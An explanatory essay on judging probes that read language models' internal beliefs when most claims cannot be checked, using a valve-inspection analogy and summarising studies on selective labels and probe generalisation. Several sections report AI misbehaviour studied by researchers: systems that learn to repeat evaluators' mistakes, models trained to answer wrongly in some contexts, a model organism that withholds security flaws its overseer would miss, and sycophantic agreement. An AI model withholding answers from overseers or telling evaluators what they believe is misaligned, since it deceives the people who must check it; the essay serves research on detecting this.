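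Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and its most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. To estimate how an algorithm would do if it released 80, researchers take those 90 and remove the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest. If 8 of the remaining 80 failed to return, the algorithm's failure rate is 8 per 100 defendants. Researchers can compare this with the rate for a stricter judge who released 80 of 100 similar defendants. If 12 of those 80 failed to return, the judge's rate is 12 per 100.

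The comparison requires random assignment, and it assumes that the algorithm would also detain the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained. It also cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more than 90 people. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and concluded that it was useful for comparing human decisions with machine predictions.

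A company could use the same idea by assigning valves at random to several inspection crews. If one crew opens 90% of its valves, its results cover most of a typical group, including many valves that other crews would have skipped. But this does not help with the tank, because no crew would test it.

#### Filling in the missing answers

Differences between decision-makers can't help estimate outcomes for cases that all of them avoid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can produce a prediction for these defendants, but only by extrapolating from other people.

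De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when experts almost always make the same decision about a type of case, researchers should treat the experts' prediction as the outcome. They tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was known only if staff had decided to investigate. On this data, adding the experts' predictions did not change overall performance, partly because there were few referrals that staff were almost certain to reject.

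They also created partly artificial data in which the experts were always right to reject such referrals. A model trained only on investigated referrals did badly on the rejected ones, and testing it on investigated referrals did not reveal the problem.

The proposal is reasonable if the experts agree because they know the answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions for later work, but these are a central problem for decoders. If checkers labeled every unchecked claim with the engineers' opinion, an evaluation simulator would score 100% on those claims.

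#### When selection reverses a pattern

The way cases are selected for checking can make a useful warning sign look reassuring. Suppose a plant has 1,000 valves with clean maintenance logs and 200 with worrying logs. Some corrosion leaves no trace in the log but makes a valve noisy. The crew opens all 50 noisy valves with clean logs and a random half of the valves with worrying logs.

| Log | Corroded among opened valves | Corroded among unopened valves |
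|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 950 (1%) |
| Worrying | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A probe trained on the opened valves would learn to associate clean logs with corrosion. It would predict well on other valves opened for the same reasons but rank the unopened valves backwards.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar pattern in models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models on patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart examination. Among such patients, the models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither the examination nor a stress test, the AUROCs for predicting a major heart problem or death within 30 days were only 0.381 to 0.478.

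The outcomes are different, so the fall in AUROC does not measure the effect of selection alone. But AUROC values below 0.5 mean that untested patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer serious problems, as the researchers' theory predicts. Doctors often test a patient with a normal ECG because of symptoms or blood results, so a normal ECG can be associated with disease among tested patients.

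Schubert and colleagues also simulated the problem. Weighting by the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal, but weighting by each patient's true chance of being tested did. That chance also depended on information hidden from the model. In a real plant, the checkers would rarely know each case's chance of being checked unless they had set it.

### Spectrum bias

Even if inspectors open every valve in one group, the decoder's accuracy on that group may not apply to another group with a different mix of cases. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test can look excellent when researchers try it on very sick and very healthy people, then do much worse on patients with early symptoms.

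Suppose a decoder detects 95% of deep corrosion and 50% of slight corrosion.

| Corroded valves | Deep | Slight | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach | 80 | 20 | 86% |
| Hard to reach | 20 | 80 | 59% |

The decoder works the same way on both groups, but even if every inspection is correct, the 86% is accurate only for the easy-to-reach valves and is a poor prediction for the others. If the inspectors record the depth of corrosion, they can report the two detection rates separately, and readers can weight them for a different mix. To do this for the unchecked group, readers need an estimate of its mix, and the method fails if that group includes a type of corrosion the inspectors have never seen.

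Checkers can therefore learn more by looking for difficult checkable cases than by adding more easy ones. For the decoder, difficult cases might include valves with short logs, valves the engineers disagree about, and valves whose condition is not what one would expect from the log.

### Worst-case bounds

Checkers can calculate what their results establish without any assumption about the unchecked claims. Let c be the share of claims they checked, p the decoder's accuracy on those claims, and u its unknown accuracy on the rest. Then

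overall accuracy = c·p + (1 − c)·u.

Suppose the checkers resolved 30% of the claims and the decoder was right about 95% of those. Then 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% of all claims are known to be correct. The decoder's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 28.5%, if it is wrong about every unchecked claim, to 28.5% + 70% = 98.5%, if it is right about all of them. The economist Charles Manski is known for developing bounds of this kind.

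The bounds are 70 percentage points apart because the checkers did not resolve 70% of the claims. They are not a confidence interval, and measuring p more precisely would not narrow the gap. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that selectively observed outcomes cannot determine a model's average error without further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only a range when decision-makers use unrecorded information. To get a single estimate, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every type of case has some chance of being observed.

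Random selection narrows the bounds a great deal. Suppose the checkers could have resolved 80% of the claims, and they picked the 30% at random from those. Apart from sampling error, the 95% accuracy then applies to the full 80%. Only the other 20% remain unknown, so overall accuracy lies between 76% and 96%.

Bounds on sensitivity can be even wider. In the earlier example, inspectors found 80 corroded valves among those flagged and 2 among the 83 unflagged valves they opened. If they had not chosen the 83 at random, any number of the 747 unopened valves could be corroded. The decoder's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% (80/829) if all of them were to 98% (80/82) if none were. If engineers had independent grounds to believe that at most 5% of the unopened valves were corroded, the lower bound would rise to 67%.

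Checkers can have narrow bounds on a decoder's overall accuracy and still know nothing about its accuracy on the most important claims. Suppose they can estimate accuracy for 99% of the claims, and the decoder is right on 95% of those. Its overall accuracy must then be between 94% and 95%, to the nearest point. If the remaining 1% are the claims about tanks, its accuracy on those could still be anything from 0% to 100%. The checkers should therefore report the tank claims separately.

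### Reporting results under several assumptions

The worst-case bounds are usually too wide to guide a decision, but checkers can narrow them by stating what they assume about the unchecked claims. Reporting how the result changes with the assumption is called a sensitivity analysis (the name has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a test). Here is one for the example with 30% of claims checked:

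| Assumption about the unchecked 70% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5–98.5% |
| Accuracy is no higher than on the checked claims | 28.5–95% |
| It is also at least 50% | 63.5–95% |
| It is between 75% and 95% | 81–95% |
| It is the same as on the checked claims | 95% |

Every row uses the same checks. The extra precision in the lower rows comes from the assumptions, so the checkers need to give evidence for those assumptions. Even "at least 50%" can be wrong, as it was for the models that ranked untested patients backwards.

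Readers may find it more useful to know how bad the unchecked claims would have to be to change a decision. If a plant will use the decoder only if it is at least 85% accurate overall, the unchecked claims need an accuracy of

u = (0.85 − 0.285)/0.7 = 81%.

Engineers can then discuss whether 81% is plausible for those claims, instead of arguing about the decoder's general reliability. If they need the decoder to be 85% accurate on the tank claims, the overall average does not help.

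The assumptions should depend on why the claims are unchecked. For valves the crew skipped because of a large order, an accuracy close to 95% may be reasonable. For valves hidden under insulation, the checkers might use a range from 60% to 95%, and for rare chains of failures they might report no lower bound. Checkers should choose these ranges before seeing the results, so that they can't adjust them to reach a preferred conclusion.

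Expert estimates can supply one of the scenarios, as long as the checkers also show how the result changes if the experts are wrong. The checkers should add the sampling error from the checked claims to each range.

### Can the checked cases still be informative?

The worst-case bounds treat the checked claims as unrelated to the unchecked ones, which is often too pessimistic. A probe applies the same weights to every claim. If the model represents corrosion in the same way for all valves, the probe's reading for a valve should not depend on whether a crew can reach it. Similarly, we check a thermometer at a few temperatures and then trust it at others.

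This reply is convincing when the obstacle to checking is unrelated to the model's evidence. A valve that the crew skipped because of a large order has the same kind of log and corrosion as one they opened. To assess the tank, however, the model has to combine several faults that it may never have read about together. The words "this would fail" also may not correspond to the same kind of representation as "this is corroded".

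The same mechanism can also be accurate on checkable claims and inaccurate on the rest. For example, an evaluation simulator always works the same way, but it is reliable only where its checkers can find the answer. To defend the reply, researchers therefore need evidence that the decoder reads the model's own representation of the facts, as well as evidence that it works the same way on both kinds of claim.

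Schubert and colleagues provide some support for the reply, with an important qualification. They trained further models on patients in Chongqing who had all undergone the invasive examination, and tested them on patients at another hospital who had not. Models trained to recognise three categories of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for predicting later heart problems or death. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. The training procedure and test patients were the same, so the researchers attribute the difference to whether the ECG contained evidence of the condition.

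The corresponding condition for a decoder is that the model's activations contain evidence of the answer. They plausibly do for a corroded valve whose log records a falling flow rate. This is much less certain for a valve whose log contains nothing relevant, even if the decoder gives both valves the same probability.

A decoder's warnings can be much less reliable for rare events, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every claim. If one valve in ten is corroded, a decoder with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 80 of the 100 corroded valves among 1,000, along with 90 sound ones, so 47% of its warnings would be correct. If a fault affects only one valve in 1,000, it would flag 80 of the 100 faulty valves among 100,000, along with 9,990 sound ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

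The reply therefore gives a reason to assume similar sensitivity and specificity on some unchecked claims, but not similar reliability for every warning. This reasoning is strongest for ordinary valves that were too expensive to open, and researchers can test it by opening a few of them. For the tank, they can test only parts of the argument, such as whether the decoder reads each component correctly and whether it stays accurate when transferred to harder questions.

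## Does accuracy on checkable cases carry over to uncheckable ones?

Checks alone cannot answer this question. In the earlier example of two decoders that mostly agreed, more checks eventually turned up disagreements. But if two decoders disagree only about tanks, which nobody can check, they will have the same score no matter how many checks we run.

Researchers who prefer one decoder therefore need another kind of evidence. They can study which decoders a training method tends to produce, or run experiments on questions they treat as uncheckable but can in fact answer.

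### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

Friedl and colleagues prove that a version of this problem arises for AI systems that learn from feedback. In one of their examples, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. It then has to judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. When the labels are correct, a system that predicts whether the code works scores the same as one that predicts what the engineer will write, as with the SmartVault's two possible reporters.

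They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, given what it has observed. An honest answer can still be false, just as a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a wrong call in good faith. In their set-up, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator always gives that best guess, so it always earns a reward of 1.

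Under their Theorem 5.1, if evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can predict, then every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose only 30% of a certain kind of program work, but the engineer approves 80% of them. Answering "works" earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer, "does not work", earns 0.2.

Unpredictable mistakes do less damage. Suppose the engineer writes the wrong label on a random share ε of programs, and the system gives a program a probability c of working. The chance that its label reads "works" is

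c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(c − ½).

If ε is below ½, this chance is above ½ exactly when c is, so the honest answer still earns the most. The formula also gives the probabilities that a well-fitted probe would assign after training on such labels. These would move towards 0.5, but the probe's yes/no verdicts would not change. With 10% of labels wrong, a claim that was certainly true would get 0.9. At the chemical plant, an occasional typing error in the inspection records therefore matters much less than a shared belief that valves cannot corrode under insulation.

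Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so a system that always tries to match the evaluator earns full reward. If the training method does not favor some optimally performing systems over others, it may produce this one, which will repeat the evaluator's mistakes outside training. More labels from the same situations would not help, because both goals would fit those labels too.

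### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 proves that training can go wrong in this way, but doesn't estimate how often it does. It would hold even if only one training run in a million produced an evaluation simulator. The theorem also depends on the training method being "indifferent" between two systems, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply to developers who knew which ones.

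The theorems also make the simplifying assumption that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of them. The claim about the tank may not fit if the model has no single concept for "a rare chain of failures". Theorem 5.1 also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, which is not true when warnings lead operators to replace valves.

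Friedl and colleagues study agents trained on their behaviour. A probe has no goal, and training it leaves the model unchanged, so their theorems apply to probes only by analogy. The ambiguity still applies, because the labels used to train a probe may fit both the truth and the engineers' opinion. But a probe reads activations, where truth may be easier to find than opinion. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that examine a model's internals to provide better feedback.

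### Hiding answers that somebody knows

Researchers can test how a decoder generalises to uncheckable questions by using some questions with known answers as stand-ins. They hide the answers from everyone who trains the decoder, then use them to grade it.

A 2021 proposal applied this idea to translation. A language model is trained on a large amount of English and French text, but its trainers act as if they knew only English. Using dictionaries and textbooks, they can check its answers about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences, but not about tone, such as whether an author is angry or sad. They train the model on the questions they can check, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone. Because the model already uses tone to predict French text, wrong answers would suggest that its answers leave out information it has. The proposal recommended training on only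 a few categories of question, because in the real problem developers will face a few large jumps to new kinds of question rather than thousands of small ones.

The plant's owners could run a similar test on a decoder:

1. Choose a group of valves that resembles the uncheckable cases, such as valves under insulation that a crew happened to open during a refit.
2. Hide the results for these valves from everyone who trains the decoder or chooses its layer and threshold.
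3. Train the decoder on the exposed valves and freeze it.
4. Score it on the hidden results.
5. Train another probe on half of the hidden results and test it on the rest.

The last step helps to explain a failure. If the new probe does well on insulated valves where the original decoder did badly, the activations contained the information but the original decoder did not generalize to them. If both do badly, the model may have no useful information about insulated valves.

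#### Easy and hard questions in quirky models

Mallen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the models described earlier, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They made 96 of these "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, which in the addition task, for example, depended on the size of the smaller number.

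The most demanding test trained probes on the easiest quarter of questions, with Alice in the prompt, and scored them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The probes therefore had to cope with harder questions and with untruthful output at the same time. The researchers measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, the ceiling, while those trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.53, the floor. The best method scored 0.79 and recovered about three quarters of the gap, compared with 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

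The average hides large differences between subjects. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere but only 40% on school science questions. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. A supervised probe's score on the easy questions poorly predicted which of the two it would track.

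Researchers can train methods that need no labels directly on the hard questions, but in this experiment doing so made the methods worse. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the questions. A related method fell from 54% to 36%.

These results are good evidence that a probe can carry over to harder questions of the same kind. The step was fairly small, though, because the harder questions were still addition problems and the researchers had trained every model to give correct answers in Alice's contexts, so the models very likely had the knowledge. Going from questions about a corroded valve to questions about a chain of failures that has never happened is a bigger step.

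### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets are too convenient. In those sets, truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer the model could know. They built test sets without these properties.

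The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Some methods prompt the model to judge whether a claim is true and compare its scores for "yes" and "no". One of these, bootstrapped prompting, also includes examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds. The unsupervised probes include Contrast-Consistent Search and principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction in which the "yes" and "no" versions of the claims differ most. An easy-to-hard probe is trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. None of these methods uses labels for the task on which it is tested.

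#### Features more prominent than truth

The first test set contains school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one solution at random and made it stand out.

| Change to one solution | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | More than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Less than 5 points |
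| A different grammatical tense | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement does the most damage because it is the most prominent of these features to the model.

Another test uses public statements that fact-checkers have rated for accuracy. Each statement also has a label for its political leaning, which is unrelated to its accuracy. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of PCA probes still matched the political labels better. A test on online comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

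The plant's decoder could fail in the same way if the supplier's name is more prominent in the activations than corrosion. The checkers could detect this on the exposed valves, where they have labels. But if they trained a method without labels on claims about tanks, they could not tell which feature it had found.

#### Training sets with few errors or few dangers

Some unsupervised probes must be trained on a mixture of true and false claims. Researchers append "Yes" and "No" to each claim, record the activations for both versions, and subtract each group's average to remove the effect of the appended word. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to some activation and an incorrect answer subtracts 1.

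- If half of the claims are true, the "Yes" versions average 0, and subtracting the average leaves the signal intact.
- If all of the claims are true, every "Yes" version has the value 1 and the average is also 1, so subtracting it leaves 0 for every claim.

As this reasoning predicts, the unsupervised probes did significantly worse on mathematics when their training set contained only correct solutions. But they did as well as usual, or better, when it contained only incorrect ones. The same reasoning predicts a failure there too, so it must be incomplete.

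Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe does not learn from these sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where an unsupervised probe trained on a balanced set reached 0.75. A plant has the same imbalance, since nearly all of its tanks are safe.

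#### Questions without an answer

The last test mixes mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed true or false answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political statements. The researchers measured what share of the variance in the scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean a method was about as confident about politics as about mathematics.

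Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variance for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method. The claim about the number of stars in the Milky Way posed the same problem. A decoder may give 0.95 to a claim about a tank because the model has worked out the answer, or because the decoder gives confident readings even when there is no belief to read.

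#### How much combining methods helps

Truth may be the third or tenth most prominent feature rather than the first, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions. One version weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest, and another by how well it did on the easy labelled statements. The researchers also trained a single probe on the unsupervised loss and the easy labels together.

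These combinations helped in some tests. For instance, only combined PCA probes avoided the failure on political statements. But no combination did well on everything. Weighting by agreement can fail if most of the probes respond to the same misleading feature.

Real failures could be worse than these. Training a probe without labels finds a direction but doesn't show which end of it means "true". The researchers used correct answers to choose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which nobody could do for tanks. But some of the tests are artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. Some methods could separate mathematics from politics simply because the two kinds of text look different. The tests were designed to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often these problems would occur in real tasks.

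### How quickly probes lose accuracy

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, and measured how the probes performed as test questions moved further from the training data. Like the main forecasting study, this tests whether a probe can detect the model's mistakes, not whether it can read facts about the world.

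Each probe's score measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved after discarding the ones the probe rated least reliable. A score of 1 means the probe put the answers in the best possible order, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The middle-layer probe averages activations over the answer's tokens, and the attention probe uses information about which earlier tokens the model drew on. The baseline, which requires no training, is the probability the model gave to its own answer.

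| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Attention probe, two layers | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

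The two probes are equally good on the kind of data used to train them, so someone who could check only those cases would have no reason to prefer either. On the data least like the training data, one is still useful and the other is worse than chance. Both probes beat the model's own probability only on the kind of data used to train them. Among all the methods tested on short answers, only one beat the model's own probability outside the training data, and only in one setting for one model.

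The results for longer answers were worse. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data. When a language model graded the answers, the drop was smaller, and the probe's scores on short answers from a different task rose to between 0.45 and 0.48.

Stacey and colleagues also found that new probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. They conclude that the activations contain the information, but that its relationship to correctness differs between datasets. If so, a decoder trained on valves could fail on tanks even if the model represents the truth about both.

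Their survey of earlier work helps explain why published claims conflict. No two of the papers they examined used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and 54% tested only one type of change. A claim that a probe "generalises" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the test questions differed from the training questions.

### Models that can tell which questions will be checked

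So far we have assumed that the model treats checkable and uncheckable questions alike, and that any difference comes from the decoder. But a model that could distinguish them might behave differently on each, and its record on checked questions would then be a poor guide to the rest. It could do this without information about the inspection schedule, because "this valve will leak by December" is plainly easier to check than "this tank will empty within 30 years".

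*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to search code for security flaws, report those its overseer would probably find anyway, and withhold those the overseer would probably miss. The researchers built it so that others can test methods of recovering what it withholds. The overseer is a smaller language model, which succeeded about 8% of the time on the harder test flaws, compared with about 71% for the larger model before it was trained to withhold. The researchers look for the missing flaw in the trained model's hidden reasoning to confirm that it is withholding the flaw and has not become less capable.

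This case is artificial, and the model only has to learn a simple distinction. The researchers defined the easy flaws as two related kinds of memory error and the hard ones as seven other kinds, such as memory leaks. The model can therefore succeed by recognising the kind of flaw, without learning more generally what its overseer can check. In a comparison model, this mechanism is explicit, because a small classifier reads the activations, sorts the code into easy and hard, and makes the model answer "secure" whenever it classes the code as hard. Such a classifier could work only if the activations contain information about which cases the overseer would solve.

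If a model changes only its written answer on questions that nobody will check, a probe may still recover the truth, as probes usually did with the quirky models. Finke and colleagues list methods for recovering withheld flaws, but these involve prompting, adding noise to the model and further training, so they do not test whether a probe would work. If the model's internal representation of the answer also changes on those questions, a decoder's accurate readings on checked questions give no assurance about its readings on unchecked ones.

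Checkers can reduce the risk by recording all the decoder's readings before choosing which ones to check. The model then has no information about which valves the crew will open, though it may still have information that nobody will test the tank.

Checkers can also look for unusual activity inside the model. Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to probe readings from all the layers on Alice's easy questions, with no examples of untruthful behaviour. The detector measured how far readings on new questions departed from the usual pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. A similar detector could alert checkers that the model is processing the tank question unusually. But it could also raise an alarm just because the question is unusual, so an alarm would justify investigation without proving that the model is withholding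 something.

### Reasons to expect accuracy to carry over

There is also evidence that decoders can carry over to tasks that have almost nothing in common with their training task. The probe trained on number comparisons detected malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87. It did much better on the larger model, and Mallen and colleagues likewise found that their probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. Stacey and colleagues' main results come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so they may understate how well decoders carry over in larger ones. Two trends on a limited range of models are not enough to predict how a probe will perform on the largest systems, but they suggest that the problem could shrink as models improve.

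#### Is truth the simpler thing to learn?

A common argument that accuracy will carry over is that training tends to find simple solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews evidence that neural networks fit simpler patterns earlier in training. If a model already represents what is true, reporting it may be simpler than working out what an evaluator would believe, including the evaluator's mistakes. The paper also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors.

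The strong model still copied other errors. Systematic mistakes can follow simple rules. For example, "agree with the user" is a short rule, and following it earns a lot of reward from evaluators who like agreement.

For a linear probe, we can work out a small case exactly. Suppose the activations contain one number for truth, which is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and another for the engineers' opinion, which is 3 or −3. The engineers are right about every labelled claim, so the signs always match. Each step of training adds some multiple of a claim's activations to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3. Now take a true claim that the engineers believe is false, and leave out the constant b. Its activations are 1 and −3, and the probe's total is proportional to

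1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8,

so the probe reads "false". If truth had the larger number instead, the total would be +8 and the reading would be "true".

The labels are the same in both versions, so the result depends entirely on which feature has the larger activations. Simplicity, in this sense, favours truth only if truth is prominent in the model. This fits the tests by Canavan and colleagues, in which the methods mostly followed the more prominent feature. Researchers can also reverse the result by rescaling the activations before training, so it depends little on evidence about truth.

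#### Telling the model how good the evaluation is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also proposes a remedy in which each training example comes with a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's weaknesses. At deployment, the developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping the model will adapt its answers to that evaluator.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was a suggestibility score. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and deployment used a label for an evaluator with no suggestibility.

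| Average over nine runs | Ordinary training | With correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the model accepted | 47.9% | 21.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.5% | 73.8% |

Shuffling the descriptions among the examples removed the benefit, so the extra text alone did not produce it. However, three of the nine runs failed, and the model continued to agree with users too often. The test was also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the training data included evaluators who rewarded the truth. Whenever s was below 1, pointing out the mistake already earned more than agreeing.

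In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When they then asked for unbiased writing, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The labels prevented only part of the decline, since the model had scored 82.0% before training on the articles.

Both experiments change what the model writes, not how a probe reads it. Applying the same idea to a probe could involve recording whether each label came from an opened valve or from an engineer who only read the log. Adding that record as one more input to a linear probe would shift all the readings from one source by a fixed amount before the sigmoid, but the probe would still weight the activations the same way for both sources. Weighting them differently would require separate weights for each source or a more elaborate decoder,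 and enough opened valves to train it.

### Why hidden answers cannot represent every unanswered question

A hidden-answer test can only use questions that someone can already answer. Researchers can hide the condition of insulated valves because a crew once opened them, but they have no record of what would happen in a tank failure that nobody has seen. People were able to answer the test questions, so those questions always differ from the real target in at least that respect.

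This matters particularly for evaluation simulators. Suppose a decoder reports what an engineer who had read every inspection report would conclude. It would pass a test on insulated valves, because that engineer would know their condition. It could still be wrong about the tank, because even that engineer may be mistaken about it. Hiding answers from the decoder's trainers can expose a decoder that copies the trainers' opinions, but not one that copies the opinions of whoever supplied the hidden answers.

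Later events partly solve this problem. If the checkers record a reading before anyone knows the outcome, a decoder that reports current expert opinion will be wrong wherever that opinion turns out to be wrong. The position of Neptune would have been a good test in 1845, a year before anyone knowingly saw the planet. This works only for questions that later events eventually settle, and the checkers cannot tell in advance which ones those will be.

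Researchers could instead test the probe on hidden answers at several distances from its training data and extrapolate the trend. If a probe trained on exposed valves were 94% accurate on other exposed valves, 90% on insulated ones and 84% on pumps, they might guess at its accuracy on tanks. But distance is hard to measure. Stacey and colleagues ordered their training sets by expected difficulty, yet the middle-layer probe scored higher when trained on several datasets from a different task (0.35) than on one from the same task (0.26). If the order of known cases is this hard to predict, researchers can have little confidence in a forecast for an unknown one.

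The translation test is also limited because a language model has probably read some of the many honest explanations of French sentences that people have written in English, so it may have learned what a truthful answer about tone looks like before the experiment begins. No such examples exist for questions whose answers nobody knows. Canavan and colleagues warn that a decoder may fail on these questions without anyone noticing until the failure causes serious harm, and that even a method that passes their tests could fail for reasons nobody has anticipated.
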